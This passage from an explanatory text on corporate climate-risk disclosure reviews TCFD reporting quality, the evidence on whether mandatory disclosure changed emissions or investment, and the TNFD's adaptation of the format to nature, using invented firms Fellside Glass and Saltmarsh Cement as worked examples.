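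On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind and repeated that its scenarios were not forecasts. It pointed out that results without the study's damage estimates, including nearly all of those on transition risk alone, were unaffected. Fellside could most likely have kept its $140 figure if it had taken the figure from the NGFS. The NGFS also promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise it. An outside check seems wise, since PIK also helps build the NGFS scenarios.

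Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, objected that the NGFS had left a flawed damage function in use. He has a point, because a warning does little for a bank that has already used the numbers in its calculations. The bank could return to the NGFS's earlier damage estimates, but the actuaries had criticised scenarios of that generation as too mild. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* rightly responded that the threat remains even if the size of the damage is disputed, but this doesn't help the bank choose which number to use.

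### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the odds of different outcomes or on the model that would produce those odds, whereas a casino knows the odds at roulette. Estimates of climate damage are a good example. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke quotes a critic who cites a test of 800 plausible damage functions, with results ranging from large economic gains to large losses. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, which summarises a report on improving these functions, gives a fourteen-fold range of uncertainty at 3°C that more data alone cannot remove. The report recommends that the NGFS publish ranges, such as damages of 44–88% at 3°C.

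Estimates still differ even among people who use the NGFS scenarios. In *Climate risks could cost Spain up to 6.8% of its GDP*, Lennkh-Yunus described estimates by the rating agency Scope for a 30-year period. Japan could gain up to 1% of its output or lose nearly 6%, depending on the scenario and model.

These disagreements strengthen the case for narrative. A story can include a war, a furnace shortage or a banking panic without an equation for each. Readers are also unlikely to mistake a story for a measurement, whereas a figure such as 27.5% looks exact even when its inputs are guesses.

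The retraction might look like further evidence for words, but I think it mostly supports numbers.

The critics could find the fault by removing one country and running the calculation again. If the study had predicted only "severe economic disruption", the claim would still stand because nobody could have tested it.

Some decisions also need a number. A central bank, for example, could not set a loan limit from a narrative. Since 15 June 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) has been able to lend banks less against the bonds of companies that a sudden climate policy or technology shock could hurt. Broeders and Gybas (2026) explain in *Climate factors* that past bond prices are a poor guide to shocks that have never happened. The ECB therefore uses a scenario to estimate how far asset values in each sector would fall, and combines this with measures of each bond's exposure and vulnerability.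 The resulting score separates more sensitive bonds from less sensitive ones, though it does not measure climate uncertainty directly.

A number's reliability depends on the calculation behind it. Fellside's carbon bill is simple arithmetic with visible inputs, so leaving it out would deprive investors of useful information. Estimates of how 3°C of warming would affect the world economy depend on a contested equation, so a company that quotes a single figure should also give the range and describe what the equation omits.

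### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision-making lets analysts use numbers without agreeing on the odds. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the early 2000s. Analysts start with a plan and define what would count as failure. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, then revise the plan and try again. They have to judge whether the conditions for failure are plausible enough to prepare for, but they don't have to estimate how likely a $140 carbon price is. A later chapter considers the method for AI for this reason.

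Suppose Fellside defines failure as losing more than $50 million a year, a quarter of its profit. The table shows the carbon price per tonne above which that happens, for different emissions cuts and shares of the extra cost passed on to customers. The figures are again illustrative.

| Share passed on | No cut | 20% cut | 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $130 | $163 | $217 |
| A quarter | $97 | $121 | $161 |
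| None | $80 | $100 | $133 |

If Fellside achieves the full 40% cut in emissions and passes on half the carbon cost, it can withstand a carbon price of $217. If it can't pass on any of the cost, the limit drops to $133, about the same as the $130 limit if it doesn't cut emissions at all. The board should therefore spend at least as much effort finding out what customers would pay as it has spent debating furnaces and carbon prices. Imports of cheap glass from countries without a carbon price would be a good signpost.

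The 2020 guidance describes a simpler related method called a reverse stress test, in which a company looks for circumstances that would make its business model unworkable. Fellside could do one in an afternoon with a whiteboard.

What counts as failure is a judgement, and it affects the result. If Fellside set the threshold at 15% of profit, the $217 limit would fall to $150. A plan that avoids failure in every combination may also cost more than the losses it prevents.

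Robust decision-making still needs a model, and it can only find failures that the model can produce. The formula behind the table holds sales constant, so running it more times would not reveal that drinks companies might switch to aluminium cans permanently. Someone at Fellside would have to think of that possibility first, perhaps while writing the narrative.

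## How good have companies' scenario disclosures been?

In October 2023, the TCFD published its sixth and last status report on how companies used its recommendations. It had used an AI tool to check whether the reports of 1,365 public companies for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 included information that appeared to match each of the eleven recommended disclosures.

In fiscal year 2022, 58% of the companies matched at least five of the eleven items, up from 18% in 2020, according to the FSB. Only 4% matched all eleven. The average company matched 5.3 items, up from 3.2, according to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*.

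Companies most often reported the metrics they used (71%), followed by their emissions and their targets (66% each), board oversight (64%), and risks and opportunities (62%). They reported least often on resilience in all three years, with 11% doing so in 2022.

### What the 11% counts

The Task Force also ran the tool on the 2022 reports of a wider group of about 3,100 companies. The FSB published those results by region, and the middle column below shows their average, weighted by the number of companies in each region. The right-hand column comes from the IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024). The foundation, the ISSB's parent body, took over the monitoring and used the same tool.

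| Recommended disclosure | About 3,100 companies, 2022 | 3,814 companies, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | 42% | 55% |
| Governance (b): management's role | 26% | 34% |
| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities | 41% | 38% |
| Strategy (b): effects on the business | 26% | 37% |
| Strategy (c): resilience | 6% | 11% |
| Risk management (a): identifying risks | 20% | 28% |
| Risk management (b): managing risks | 25% | 34% |
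| Risk management (c): fit with overall risk management | 15% | 18% |
| Metrics and targets (a): metrics | 47% | 54% |
| Metrics and targets (b): emissions | 42% | 63% |
| Metrics and targets (c): targets | 43% | 53% |

The two columns cover different companies, which may explain part of the apparent near-doubling in resilience disclosure in a year. When the IFRS Foundation ran the tool on its own sample for both years, the rate rose only from 9% to 11%. For fiscal year 2022 alone, the tool gives 6%, 9% or 11%, depending on the companies sampled.

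The foundation's average for 2023 is 5.2 items per company, close to the TCFD's 5.3. But the rates in the table add up to about 4.3 items per company, so the foundation's average probably leaves out the 18% of companies that matched none of the items.

In 2023, 18% of energy companies disclosed how resilient their strategies were under different climate scenarios, the highest rate of any industry. The rate for banks was 7%. By region, it was 22% in Europe, 8% in North America, and 4% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Companies were about twice as likely to put climate information in a sustainability report as in a financial filing, where the Task Force had wanted it.

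None of these rates measures the quality of the disclosures, which the IFRS Foundation warned the review was not designed to judge. The tool looked for matching information in 26,637 English-language documents for 2023, about seven per company. It could well count a bare claim of resilience, such as Saltmarsh Cement's poor answer in the first chapter.

### What human readers found

In *TCFD disclosures and climate in the financial statements* (2022), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting and auditing in the UK, reviewed the annual reports of 25 companies with a premium listing in London. The reports were from the first year that a stock market rule made these companies address the TCFD format. Staff compared each report with the Task Force's detailed guidance and marked each element as provided, partly provided or missing. The FRC chose mostly larger companies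 in industries exposed to climate change, and it expected them to be ahead of the market.

Of the 25 companies, 19 said they had followed all the recommendations. Fewer than half gave everything listed in the general guidance on each of the three strategy items. On all four pillars, the FRC rated compliance lower than the companies did, though the gap was smaller for risk management, where companies mostly describe processes.

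Of the 25 companies, 22 described how resilient their strategy would be under different scenarios, but only seven of them gave numbers. The other three said they had done no scenario analysis and when they expected to publish some.

Human readers found a resilience disclosure at 88% of these companies, while the AI tool found one at 11% of companies worldwide. Much of the difference must come from the sample, since the human readers looked at large British companies in exposed industries that had just come under a new rule. Some may come from how disclosures were judged, because a reader who accepts any description of resilience will count more companies than a tool that looks for particular content. The percentage of companies that "disclose resilience" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as disclosure.

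The FCA, which wrote the rule, looked briefly at 171 companies' reports for the same year and closely at 31. It found that 81% of companies claimed to have followed seven key recommendations, but several of them gave very limited detail, according to Board Agenda's *FCA and FRC review TCFD disclosures by listed companies* (2022). The missing details were often figures, including those for scenario analysis. The 81% probably does not cover resilience, because the seven recommendations seem to be the seven of the eleven items that the FCA had said it particularly expected (both on governance, all three on risk management, and the first two on strategy). It expected slightly less on resilience and metrics.

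Financial firms have done little better at drawing conclusions. EY's *How progress in TCFD disclosures can advance climate reporting* found that 35% of the firms in its sample used scenario analysis to assess their resilience. EY sells advice on such reports, so it has some interest in finding fault with them, but its figure is close to the 28% of companies in the FRC's sample that gave numbers.

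### The recurring faults

The FRC named the companies whose passages it reprinted as good examples but not those whose disclosures it found weak, so this section can't name the companies responsible for most of the faults below.

The least informative disclosures assert resilience without explaining it. Some companies in the FRC's sample made a blanket statement that a diversified portfolio protected them from climate change. A company with 40 factories could make up the output lost when one floods, but only if the others have spare capacity and do not flood in the same year. The companies did not make clear whether their other sites could make up the losses. Prudential, the insurer, did better by showing how physical risk would affect the different areas where it operates.

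Most companies said which scenarios they had used, often ones from the IPCC or the International Energy Agency, but fewer explained why they had chosen them, what they had assumed or how they had done the analysis. Without the assumptions, an investor cannot tell whether a company's good results reflect a strong business or optimistic assumptions. Many companies also defined "short", "medium" and "long" term without relating those periods to how long their assets would last. The FRC praised BP for listing its assumptions for each scenario and each part of its business, and Unilever for estimating what carbon would cost it at several dates.

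Few of the 25 companies seem to have used only mild scenarios. Twenty-two used a scenario of 2°C or lower, and 21 used one with severe warming. But as the actuaries quoted in the previous chapter complained, a scenario with severe warming can still produce mild results, and a reader who checks only the temperature would miss this.

A few of the FRC's 25 companies ran their scenarios on only a sample of assets or products, which is a reasonable way to start if the sample includes the assets most at risk. Only five described their risks and opportunities in detail by region or sector.

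A few companies described their low-carbon activities at length but did not make clear how much revenue they expected from them. Several were counting on new technology to meet their climate targets but did not always say where it would come from. A steelmaker that assumes cheap hydrogen in every scenario, for example, has not tested what happens if hydrogen stays expensive.

Companies often do not show that scenario analysis led to any decision. In the FRC's sample, 17 companies indicated that scenarios informed their strategy and financial planning, but they gave less detail on how. Only three quantified how climate would affect their revenue or costs, and only four described in detail both their short-term and long-term plans for dealing with it. Some companies may have changed their plans without disclosing it, but investors cannot distinguish them from companies that did not act on the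 analysis.

The last fault is the easiest to check because it involves two parts of the same document. Some companies discussed climate change at length in the front of the annual report but wrote only generic sentences about it in the accounts. Others said they planned to replace certain equipment but did not explain how climate had affected their estimate of how long it would last.

The estimate matters because it affects profit. Suppose Fellside Glass values its gas furnaces at $80 million in its accounts and expects to use them for another 20 years. It spreads the cost evenly, at $4 million a year. If it has decided to replace the furnaces in five years, it should charge $16 million a year, which lowers its annual profit by $12 million. A scenario alone would not require this change. If Fellside announces the replacement in its climate pages but keeps the 20-year estimate in its accounts,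 either the plan is not firm or the reported profit is too high.

### Why companies find it hard

The FSB reported that nearly 90% of the more than 200 companies in a 2022 TCFD survey rated the resilience item somewhat or very difficult. Companies in the FRC's review that left something out mostly blamed missing data or a lack of modelling skills. Those are real problems in a first year, when companies had to set up new processes and collect information from suppliers, with few good examples to copy. They are also the two excuses that the UK rule mentions, so companies had a reason to choose them over others.

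Rolls-Royce gave one of the more candid explanations for not fully complying, though it concerned emissions rather than scenarios. In 2021, the company published an estimate of its total emissions, including those from customers using its products. When writing its annual report, it reconsidered how complete and robust the calculation was, left the figure out, and declared that it did not fully comply. Readers learn more from that admission than from a claim of full compliance that fails a check against the guidance.

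Gaps in one company's disclosures also limit what others can disclose. A bank, for example, cannot say much about its own resilience without information about its borrowers' resilience. Investment managers and pension funds told the TCFD that their biggest obstacle was insufficient information from the companies they invest in. Among managers, 62% cited public companies, while 84% of the pension funds and other asset owners cited private investments.

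National authorities told the FSB that companies still lacked detailed methods for scenario analysis and that many of the people involved lacked the knowledge to do it. The authorities expected smaller companies to find the work more burdensome. A company with 200 employees, for example, may not be able to spare several people for the months a full exercise can take.

The effects of secrecy and legal risk are harder to assess, because a company is unlikely to say in its annual report what it left out for those reasons. Both could plausibly deter the best disclosures most. Fellside's plan to reserve an early place in the queue for electric furnaces is useful to investors, but publishing it would also encourage rivals to join the queue. If Fellside publishes the carbon price at which it would close a plant, workers and lenders may react long before the price reaches that level. Respondents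 to the TCFD's consultations had already raised the fear of lawsuits.

Poor data can explain why a company gives a range instead of a single figure, but not why a company with a finished scenario analysis does not say which carbon price it used.

### Did compulsory reporting improve quality?

UK companies offer some evidence, since the government and the FCA made reporting compulsory in stages. Under the FCA's "comply or explain" rule, a premium-listed company must state whether it has made the TCFD disclosures and, if it has left any out, say why and what it will do about it.

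The rule clearly increased the amount of reporting. Just over half of the FRC's 25 companies had made at least some TCFD disclosures for 2020, and all 25 reported on governance for 2021. Quality seems to have risen too, at least in places. The FRC found that 22 of the 25 mentioned climate risks in their financial statements, which it called a significant improvement on its previous review in 2020. It also thought that many of the new reports gave investors a better basis for decisions. But the FRC was partly assessing its own work, because it helps to supervise the rule. The figure of 22 also counts companies that only mentioned climate risks, and many of the mentions were generic.

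The UK later added a separate reporting duty to company law. It also covers large private companies and companies on AIM, the London market for smaller firms. Linklaters' *UK FRC review of climate-related financial disclosures by AIM and large private* explains that this duty is less detailed than the TCFD format but stricter about how companies report. Companies must make all the disclosures in the annual report unless an exemption applies, whereas under the TCFD format they may explain a gap or publish elsewhere.

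In January 2025, the FRC published a review of these companies' first compulsory reports. According to ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, the review found uneven quality, gaps in the information and missing scenario analysis (*FRC review benchmarks climate-related financial disclosures*, 2025). The law requires the companies to analyse how resilient their business model and strategy are under different scenarios. The law firm Browne Jacobson quotes the FRC's finding that "several companies failed to provide any analysis", while others wrote passages that were not specific enough to their company.

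Some companies therefore left out the analysis even though the law required it. The companies under this stricter law were generally smaller and less experienced than those under the stock market rule, so comparing the two groups does not establish that the law worked less well. The FRC did not check in 2025 whether the disclosures agreed with the financial statements, so it is unclear from the two reviews whether such inconsistencies became less common.

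A better test would score the same companies' resilience disclosures before and after a rule, using the same criteria, and compare the results with those of similar companies that the rule did not cover. The FRC's reviews do not do this, and both looked at companies in their first year, when quality is likely to be lowest. On this evidence, making disclosure mandatory gets more companies to report and probably raises the standard of the simpler items. The evidence that it improves resilience disclosures is much weaker.

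IFRS S2 makes scenario analysis compulsory and will provide a larger test of companies' disclosures. The IFRS Foundation reported that by September 2024, 30 jurisdictions had decided to use the ISSB's standards or were taking steps to introduce them. It worried that some would remove requirements when they did. Independent checking might also help. In the FRC's 2022 sample, 21 of the 25 companies had paid for some outside assurance on their climate reporting, but it was not always clear what the checker had done. The FRC asked companies to avoid words such as "verified" that could imply a more thorough check than they had paid for.

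### Telling an informative disclosure from an empty one

A quick way to judge a resilience disclosure is to cross out the company's name. If the text would fit a competitor equally well, the company has probably disclosed nothing about itself.

The checklist below is for reading a scenario disclosure more closely. Most of its questions are based on what the FRC expects companies to explain, and the ones about failure and omissions come from the methods in the previous chapter. The informative answers are examples of what Fellside might write about its 2°C scenario.

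| Question | Empty answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the company choose these scenarios? | "We considered a range of recognised climate scenarios." | "Carbon is our largest climate cost, so we chose a scenario in which its price rises steeply within the life of our next furnaces." |
| Which assumptions matter most? | "Carbon prices are expected to increase." | "The price reaches $140 a tonne, and customers pay half of the extra cost." |
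| What happens to the company? | "The impact would be manageable." | "We lose $55 million of annual profit if emissions stay the same and $27 million if we cut them by 40%." |
| When would the plan fail? | "Our strategy is resilient." | "We cannot accept a loss above $50 million a year. If customers pay none of the extra cost, we lose $54 million even with the 40% cut." |
| What has the company decided as a result? | "The findings inform our strategic planning." | "The board has approved money to reserve a grid connection by 2028. We will order electric furnaces if the government legislates for a carbon price above $80." |
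| Do the accounts agree? | "We have considered climate change in preparing the accounts." | "We now expect to replace our gas furnaces in five years instead of 20, which reduces this year's profit by $12 million." |
| What did the analysis leave out? | No answer | "We held sales constant, so the figures exclude any customers who switch to aluminium cans." |

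## Did TCFD reporting change what companies and investors did?

The case for climate disclosure assumes that companies report their risks, investors use the reports to price shares and loans, money moves away from badly exposed companies, and those companies change so that they can raise money cheaply again.

Saltmarsh Cement, for example, might report that a carbon price of $80 a tonne would wipe out its profit. Investors would then pay less for its shares, and its bank would charge more for a loan to build another ordinary kiln. Management might then find that a lower-carbon kiln had become cheaper. If any of these steps fails, the report does not change the company's emissions.

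In *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures*, Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021) called climate disclosure rules a second-best policy. Economists widely favour taxing emissions or making companies trade permits for them, but governments have found that politically difficult. The average global carbon price was then $3 a tonne, while researchers thought it needed to be $40–80 or more.

There is also a shorter route that bypasses investors. As the Task Force hoped, writing the report may itself change how a company works.

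### Did the TCFD's supporters disclose more?

*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, 2021) tested the first link with a language model called ClimateBERT. The researchers trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. The model assigns text to one of the four pillars, which let them measure how much of a company's reporting fell under each. For example, a passage about a board's climate committee counts as governance, and one about an emissions goal counts as metrics and targets. A later version of the study covered reports from 2015 to 2020 by 818 companies that supported the TCFD, according to *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues, 2022).

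The share of text on the four pillars rose by only about 1.9 percentage points after the Task Force published its recommendations, or roughly 19 paragraphs in a report of 1,000. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Companies outside energy and utilities still disclosed particularly little on strategy and metrics, the two pillars investors most need to judge how exposed a company is. Bingler and colleagues concluded that companies were choosing to report under the headings that revealed the least, and suspected that some had only rearranged what they already published.

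The charge of cherry-picking is a little unfair, because the format asks for disclosures on strategy and metrics only when they are material. A company that wrote mainly about its committees may have been hiding its exposure or following the instructions. Counting text also undervalues figures, since a table of Saltmarsh's losses at three carbon prices would take less space than a page about its audit committee.

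The finding seems to clash with the TCFD's own reviews, in which metrics were the item companies reported most often, because the two used different measures. The TCFD counted companies that disclosed anything on an item, while ClimateBERT measured how much they wrote about it. A company with one emissions figure and four pages on governance would count as reporting metrics in the TCFD's reviews but score low on metrics with ClimateBERT.

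Later studies reached different conclusions about which pillars grew. Auzepy and colleagues examined 3,335 reports from 188 banks that supported the TCFD and found particularly strong growth in disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets. Among narrower topics, the banks scored lower on lending to fossil fuel companies, the use of climate scenario models, and links between climate and executive pay. These scores are a model's estimates of how likely a passage is to match a topic. The researchers treated a high score as a sign of quality, but a passage can clearly be about scenarios and still be useless.

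Bingler and colleagues looked only at TCFD supporters, so they could not tell whether other companies had changed by the same amount. Hejrani's doctoral study, *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*, compared American supporters with non-supporters from 2011 to 2023. After 2017, supporters disclosed significantly more overall and on every pillar except metrics. But companies chose whether to support the TCFD, and those that did may have been planning to report more anyway.

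Some of the growth also started before the format existed. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (Friederich, Kaack and colleagues, 2021) found that 337 European companies began mentioning climate risks much more often around 2015, two years before the Task Force's final report. Mentions rose markedly both in France, which had a disclosure law, and in the UK, which had not yet made TCFD reporting compulsory. The trend is only a rough guide, since the model used to find these mentions missed more than half of the relevant passages in a test.

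In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a tool for detecting cheap talk. In an article for the PRI, an investor network, they wrote that supporting the TCFD led to more cheap talk. Cheap talk fell at companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change. Companies may therefore write more usefully when a particular investor questions them than when they have only signed up to a format.

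### Did investors use the information?

Investors say they want climate reports. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (Garrido-Merchán, González-Barthe and Coronado Vaca, 2023) cites a survey in which 51% of institutional investors considered climate reporting as important as financial reporting, and almost a third considered it more important. Share prices are better evidence than surveys, because investors lose money when they misprice shares.

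Hejrani looked at share prices in the three days around the filing of each annual report. When TCFD supporters had increased their climate disclosure, their shares tended to do better than expected, but there was no such pattern for non-supporters. This suggests that investors noticed the reports, but they may not have priced in the risks. Saltmarsh's news about an $80 carbon price, for example, ought to lower its share price. If more disclosure generally goes with higher share prices, investors may be rewarding openness, or companies with good news may be disclosing more.

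Hejrani also describes a 2024 study by Demers and colleagues with less encouraging results. It used the TCFD-style answers that companies gave to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data by questionnaire. Investors did not seem to find companies' own estimates of climate's financial effects credible or important enough to affect prices. Hejrani objects that CDP answers are a poor test of market reaction because the questionnaire runs to over 100 pages and companies can keep their answers from the general public. The objection is fair, but the evidence for the second link is still one favourable study and one mixed one.

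### What happened when the UK required one number

Better evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes from a much narrower rule. In 2013, four years before the Task Force's final report, the UK began requiring listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but it did not require them to cut those emissions.

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied the rule in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a similar group outside it. For example, if the UK companies' emissions fell from 100 to 88 while those of their European peers fell from 100 to 96, the estimated effect of the rule would be only the gap, about 8%.

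Factories in the EU's emissions trading system had to report verified emissions before and after 2013. The researchers traced the factories to their owners and compared 24 UK companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. They excluded closed sites and power producers, whose carbon costs the UK government had raised separately in 2013.

The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by roughly 10% relative to sales, so the cut did not come only from producing less. The researchers found no significant effect on gross margins.

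The result is surprising because the information was already public. Anyone could have looked up each factory in the EU's register and added up the figures, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies already reported to CDP. The rule mainly put the total where customers, employees and investors would see it. Downar and colleagues compare this to a pillory. They also cite a study of American mining companies, which became safer after a law required their annual reports to include accident records they had already filed with a regulator.

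The 8% gap lasted about two years, after which the two groups converged again. The calculation gives every company equal weight, but about half of the UK observations were below 47,000 tonnes a year while the mean was above 800,000. Total emissions may therefore have fallen by more or less than 8%. The data covers only direct emissions from European sites, so a company could have lowered its figure by shutting its own generator and buying electricity instead. The same law introduced other reporting duties, and the researchers could not rule out that these contributed.

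Estimates of the effect also vary. A 2020 working paper by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18%, about twice the published figure. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and found a reduction of about 16%. According to Downar and colleagues, that study used voluntary reports and outside estimates instead of verified factory data. Jouvenot and Krueger described the operational changes behind the cuts as costly, whereas Downar and colleagues found no significant increase in production costs.

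Some evidence suggests that investors cared about this number. Another version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* found that shares in companies with low emissions for their industry did unusually well, while shares in high emitters did unusually badly. *Stock market reaction to mandatory carbon disclosure announcements* found little effect on the market as a whole, but losses for carbon-intensive companies with many institutional owners. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, so these losses are at least indirect evidence that the rule raised the cost of capital for heavy emitters.

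None of this evidence tests the four-pillar format, because the UK rule required only one of the format's eleven items, emissions. It left out scenarios, resilience and the description of climate governance.

### Compulsory reports in the TCFD's form

New Zealand provides a more direct test. Its law requires about 200 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers to report under standards based on the four pillars, for financial years starting in 2023. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score reports against the standards. Scores had been rising gradually, then jumped when the requirement took effect. But companies made heavy use of first-year exemptions, particularly the one that let them leave out the financial effects of climate change, which investors would need for pricing.

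The study also compared fund managers covered by the law with others. After reporting became compulsory, the covered managers' portfolios became less carbon-intensive and earned better sustainability ratings. Results were mixed for the earlier date when parliament passed the law. Gehricke had support from the board that wrote the standards, though this does not make the findings wrong.

Even if this shows capital moving, it doesn't show that emissions fell. A fund can lower its carbon intensity by selling its Saltmarsh shares to another fund, and the kilns will emit as much as before. The sale matters to the climate only if enough funds do the same to make it more expensive for Saltmarsh to raise money. The fund managers also had to publish their own reports, so they may have changed their portfolios to look better to their readers, without learning anything from the companies' disclosures.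 Gehricke and colleagues left the effect on companies' emissions for future research because the data did not exist yet.

*Mandatory TCFD Disclosure and Corporate Financial Performance* (2025) found that non-financial companies in the UK had higher profits after TCFD reporting became compulsory, and concluded that climate transparency can be a "strategic asset" for them. This conflicts with Downar and colleagues' finding that margins stayed flat under the emissions rule. The compulsory TCFD years also included the recovery from the pandemic and a jump in energy prices, which makes it hard to isolate the rule's effect. Higher profits also do not show that companies reduced their climate risk or their emissions.

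### Can disclosure redirect capital at all?

Some critics think the chain would fail even if every report were excellent. If investors expect the carbon price to stay at $20, they can read a perfect account of how an $80 price would affect Saltmarsh and still sensibly keep their shares. The harm that heavy emitters cause others does not reduce their profits until somebody makes them pay for it, as Armour and colleagues point out, and disclosure alone does not make them pay.

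Ameli and colleagues made a broader objection in a 2020 paper subtitled "why transparency is not enough". Friederich and colleagues cite it when they warn against expecting better information to change investors' behaviour automatically. The geographer Brett Christophers has similarly criticised disclosure policy for relying on financial markets to correct themselves less than a decade after those markets misjudged the risks that led to the 2008 crisis.

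Armour and colleagues agree that voluntary reporting has "failed to turn the tide", but they want stronger disclosure rules that require data on individual assets, standard scenarios, emissions figures and details of net-zero pledges. These rules would help investors who lack information, but would do less to influence those who already have it and have no financial reason to act on it.

Defenders of the TCFD can reply that the format was meant to do more than redirect capital. Bingler and colleagues describe one of its two aims as improving how institutions understand and manage their own climate risk. The format also gave governments a structure to turn into law, as New Zealand did. In a survey by Gehricke and colleagues, companies that had started reporting early most often said they did so for their reputation and to bring climate risk into their strategy, followed by preparing for the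 law.

This reply's claim about regulation is stronger than its claim about boards, since the four pillars are now in IFRS S2 and several national regimes. But those rules mostly require more disclosure, which is very different from limiting emissions. The claim about boards is plausible but largely untested. Companies' own explanations in a survey are weak evidence, and none of these studies measured whether having to write a report changed a board's decisions.

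### Why emissions figures may work better than narrative

Downar and colleagues cite conditions under which a reporting rule should change the thing reported. The standard must be precise, and somebody must enforce it. The report must make the facts more visible, and those facts must matter to the company's value. Managers must also be able to improve the result and have a reason to do so.

Emissions meet these conditions fairly well. A plant manager can measure them, an outsider can check them, and the company can lower them only by burning less fuel or moving the work elsewhere. A description of board oversight meets few of the conditions. Saltmarsh could improve that part of its report by hiring a better writer, and readers would struggle to tell whether the board had also changed.

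The evidence therefore supports the claim that putting a measured, checked figure in a prominent report has a modest and perhaps temporary effect on behaviour. For the narrative items, it supports only the weaker claim that companies will write more, and will follow the standard more closely when the law requires it. Nobody has yet shown that the four-part report as a whole makes companies emit less or take fewer risks, but the mandatory rules are too new for this to count as evidence of failure.

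## Did the format work when it was applied to nature?

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) set out to do for forests, fresh water, soil and wildlife what the TCFD had done for climate. Its 40 members were senior executives from companies and financial institutions. Its founders and funders included seven governments, two foundations and the United Nations Development Programme. *Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023) followed two years of consultation and more than 200 pilot tests.

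Nature is harder to fit into a common format than climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a company emits it, so a company can add up its tonnes and an investor can compare the totals. Nature has no common unit for combining the water a company uses with the hectares it quarries or the birds it disturbs. Even a total for water alone can mislead, because the damage depends on where the water is taken. Suppose Saltmarsh Cement has an estuary plant in a wet region and an inland plant drawing on a river that runs low every summer. If the company uses 30,000 fewer cubic metres of water at the estuary plant and 10,000 more at the inland plant, its total falls by 20,000 but the damage probably grows.

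### Fourteen items instead of eleven

The TNFD kept the four pillars and, by its own account, all eleven TCFD items. Most of the changes are in the details.

| Pillar | What the TNFD asks for | Compared with the TCFD |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A. Board oversight | Copied, with dependencies and impacts added |
| Governance | B. Management's role | Copied, with the same addition |
| Governance | C. Human rights policies, and engagement with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and others affected | New |
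| Strategy | A. Issues over the short, medium and long term | Copied, with dependencies and impacts added |
| Strategy | B. Effects on the business and its plans | Copied, with the value chain and any transition plans added |
| Strategy | C. Resilience under different scenarios | Copied, but without a 2°C scenario or any equivalent |
| Strategy | D. Locations of assets and activities in priority places | New |
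| Risk and impact management | A(i). How the company identifies and assesses issues in its own operations | Half of a TCFD item |
| Risk and impact management | A(ii). How it does so among suppliers and customers | The other half |
| Risk and impact management | B. How it manages the issues | Copied, with dependencies and impacts added |
| Risk and impact management | C. Fit with overall risk management | Copied |
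| Metrics and targets | A. Metrics for risks and opportunities | Copied |
| Metrics and targets | B. Metrics for dependencies and impacts | Takes the place of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Metrics and targets | C. Targets and performance | Copied, with dependencies and impacts added |

The TNFD could copy the TCFD's questions about boards, managers and risk registers almost word for word because they were not specific to climate. It also kept the rule that governance and risk management disclosures are exempt from the materiality test. It had to rewrite the items that depended on a fact about carbon. In the clearest case, it replaced the TCFD's request for a specific quantity, emissions, with a question about which metrics the company uses.

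Dependencies are what a business needs from nature, often without paying for it, such as bees that pollinate crops or mangroves that hold back floods. Impacts are what the business does to nature. The TCFD could leave out both categories because one company's emissions hardly change the weather at its own sites, whereas a bottling company that pumps its aquifer dry loses the water it needs.

The TNFD asks for locations because the harm done by taking the same amount of water can vary greatly from one valley to the next. It split the item on identifying risks because much of the damage happens on land the reporting company doesn't own. A chocolate factory may do little harm itself while the farms that supply it replace forest with cocoa, and a single question would let the company describe only the factory.

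People who live beside a mine or plantation often rely on the same water and forest, and they may notice problems before the company's head office does. They can also stop a project. The TNFD pointed to mining and agrochemical companies that had mishandled their impacts and then faced lawsuits or failed to get permits.

The TNFD left open whose decisions the information should serve. It allows two approaches to materiality. Under the first, which the TCFD and the ISSB use, a company reports what matters to investors. Under the second, which matches the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the company also reports what matters to people concerned about its effects on the world.

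### Finding out what to report

LEAP (locate, evaluate, assess, prepare) is the TNFD's method for working out what belongs in the report. Saltmarsh could apply it as follows, again with invented figures.

To locate where it comes into contact with nature, the company lists its plants, quarries and main suppliers and marks those in sensitive places. The estuary plant is behind 60 hectares of tidal marsh.

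The company then evaluates its dependencies and impacts on nature. The plant depends on the marsh, which weakens waves before they reach the flood wall. But the company's barges need a dredged channel, and the dredging destroys about a hectare of marsh a year.

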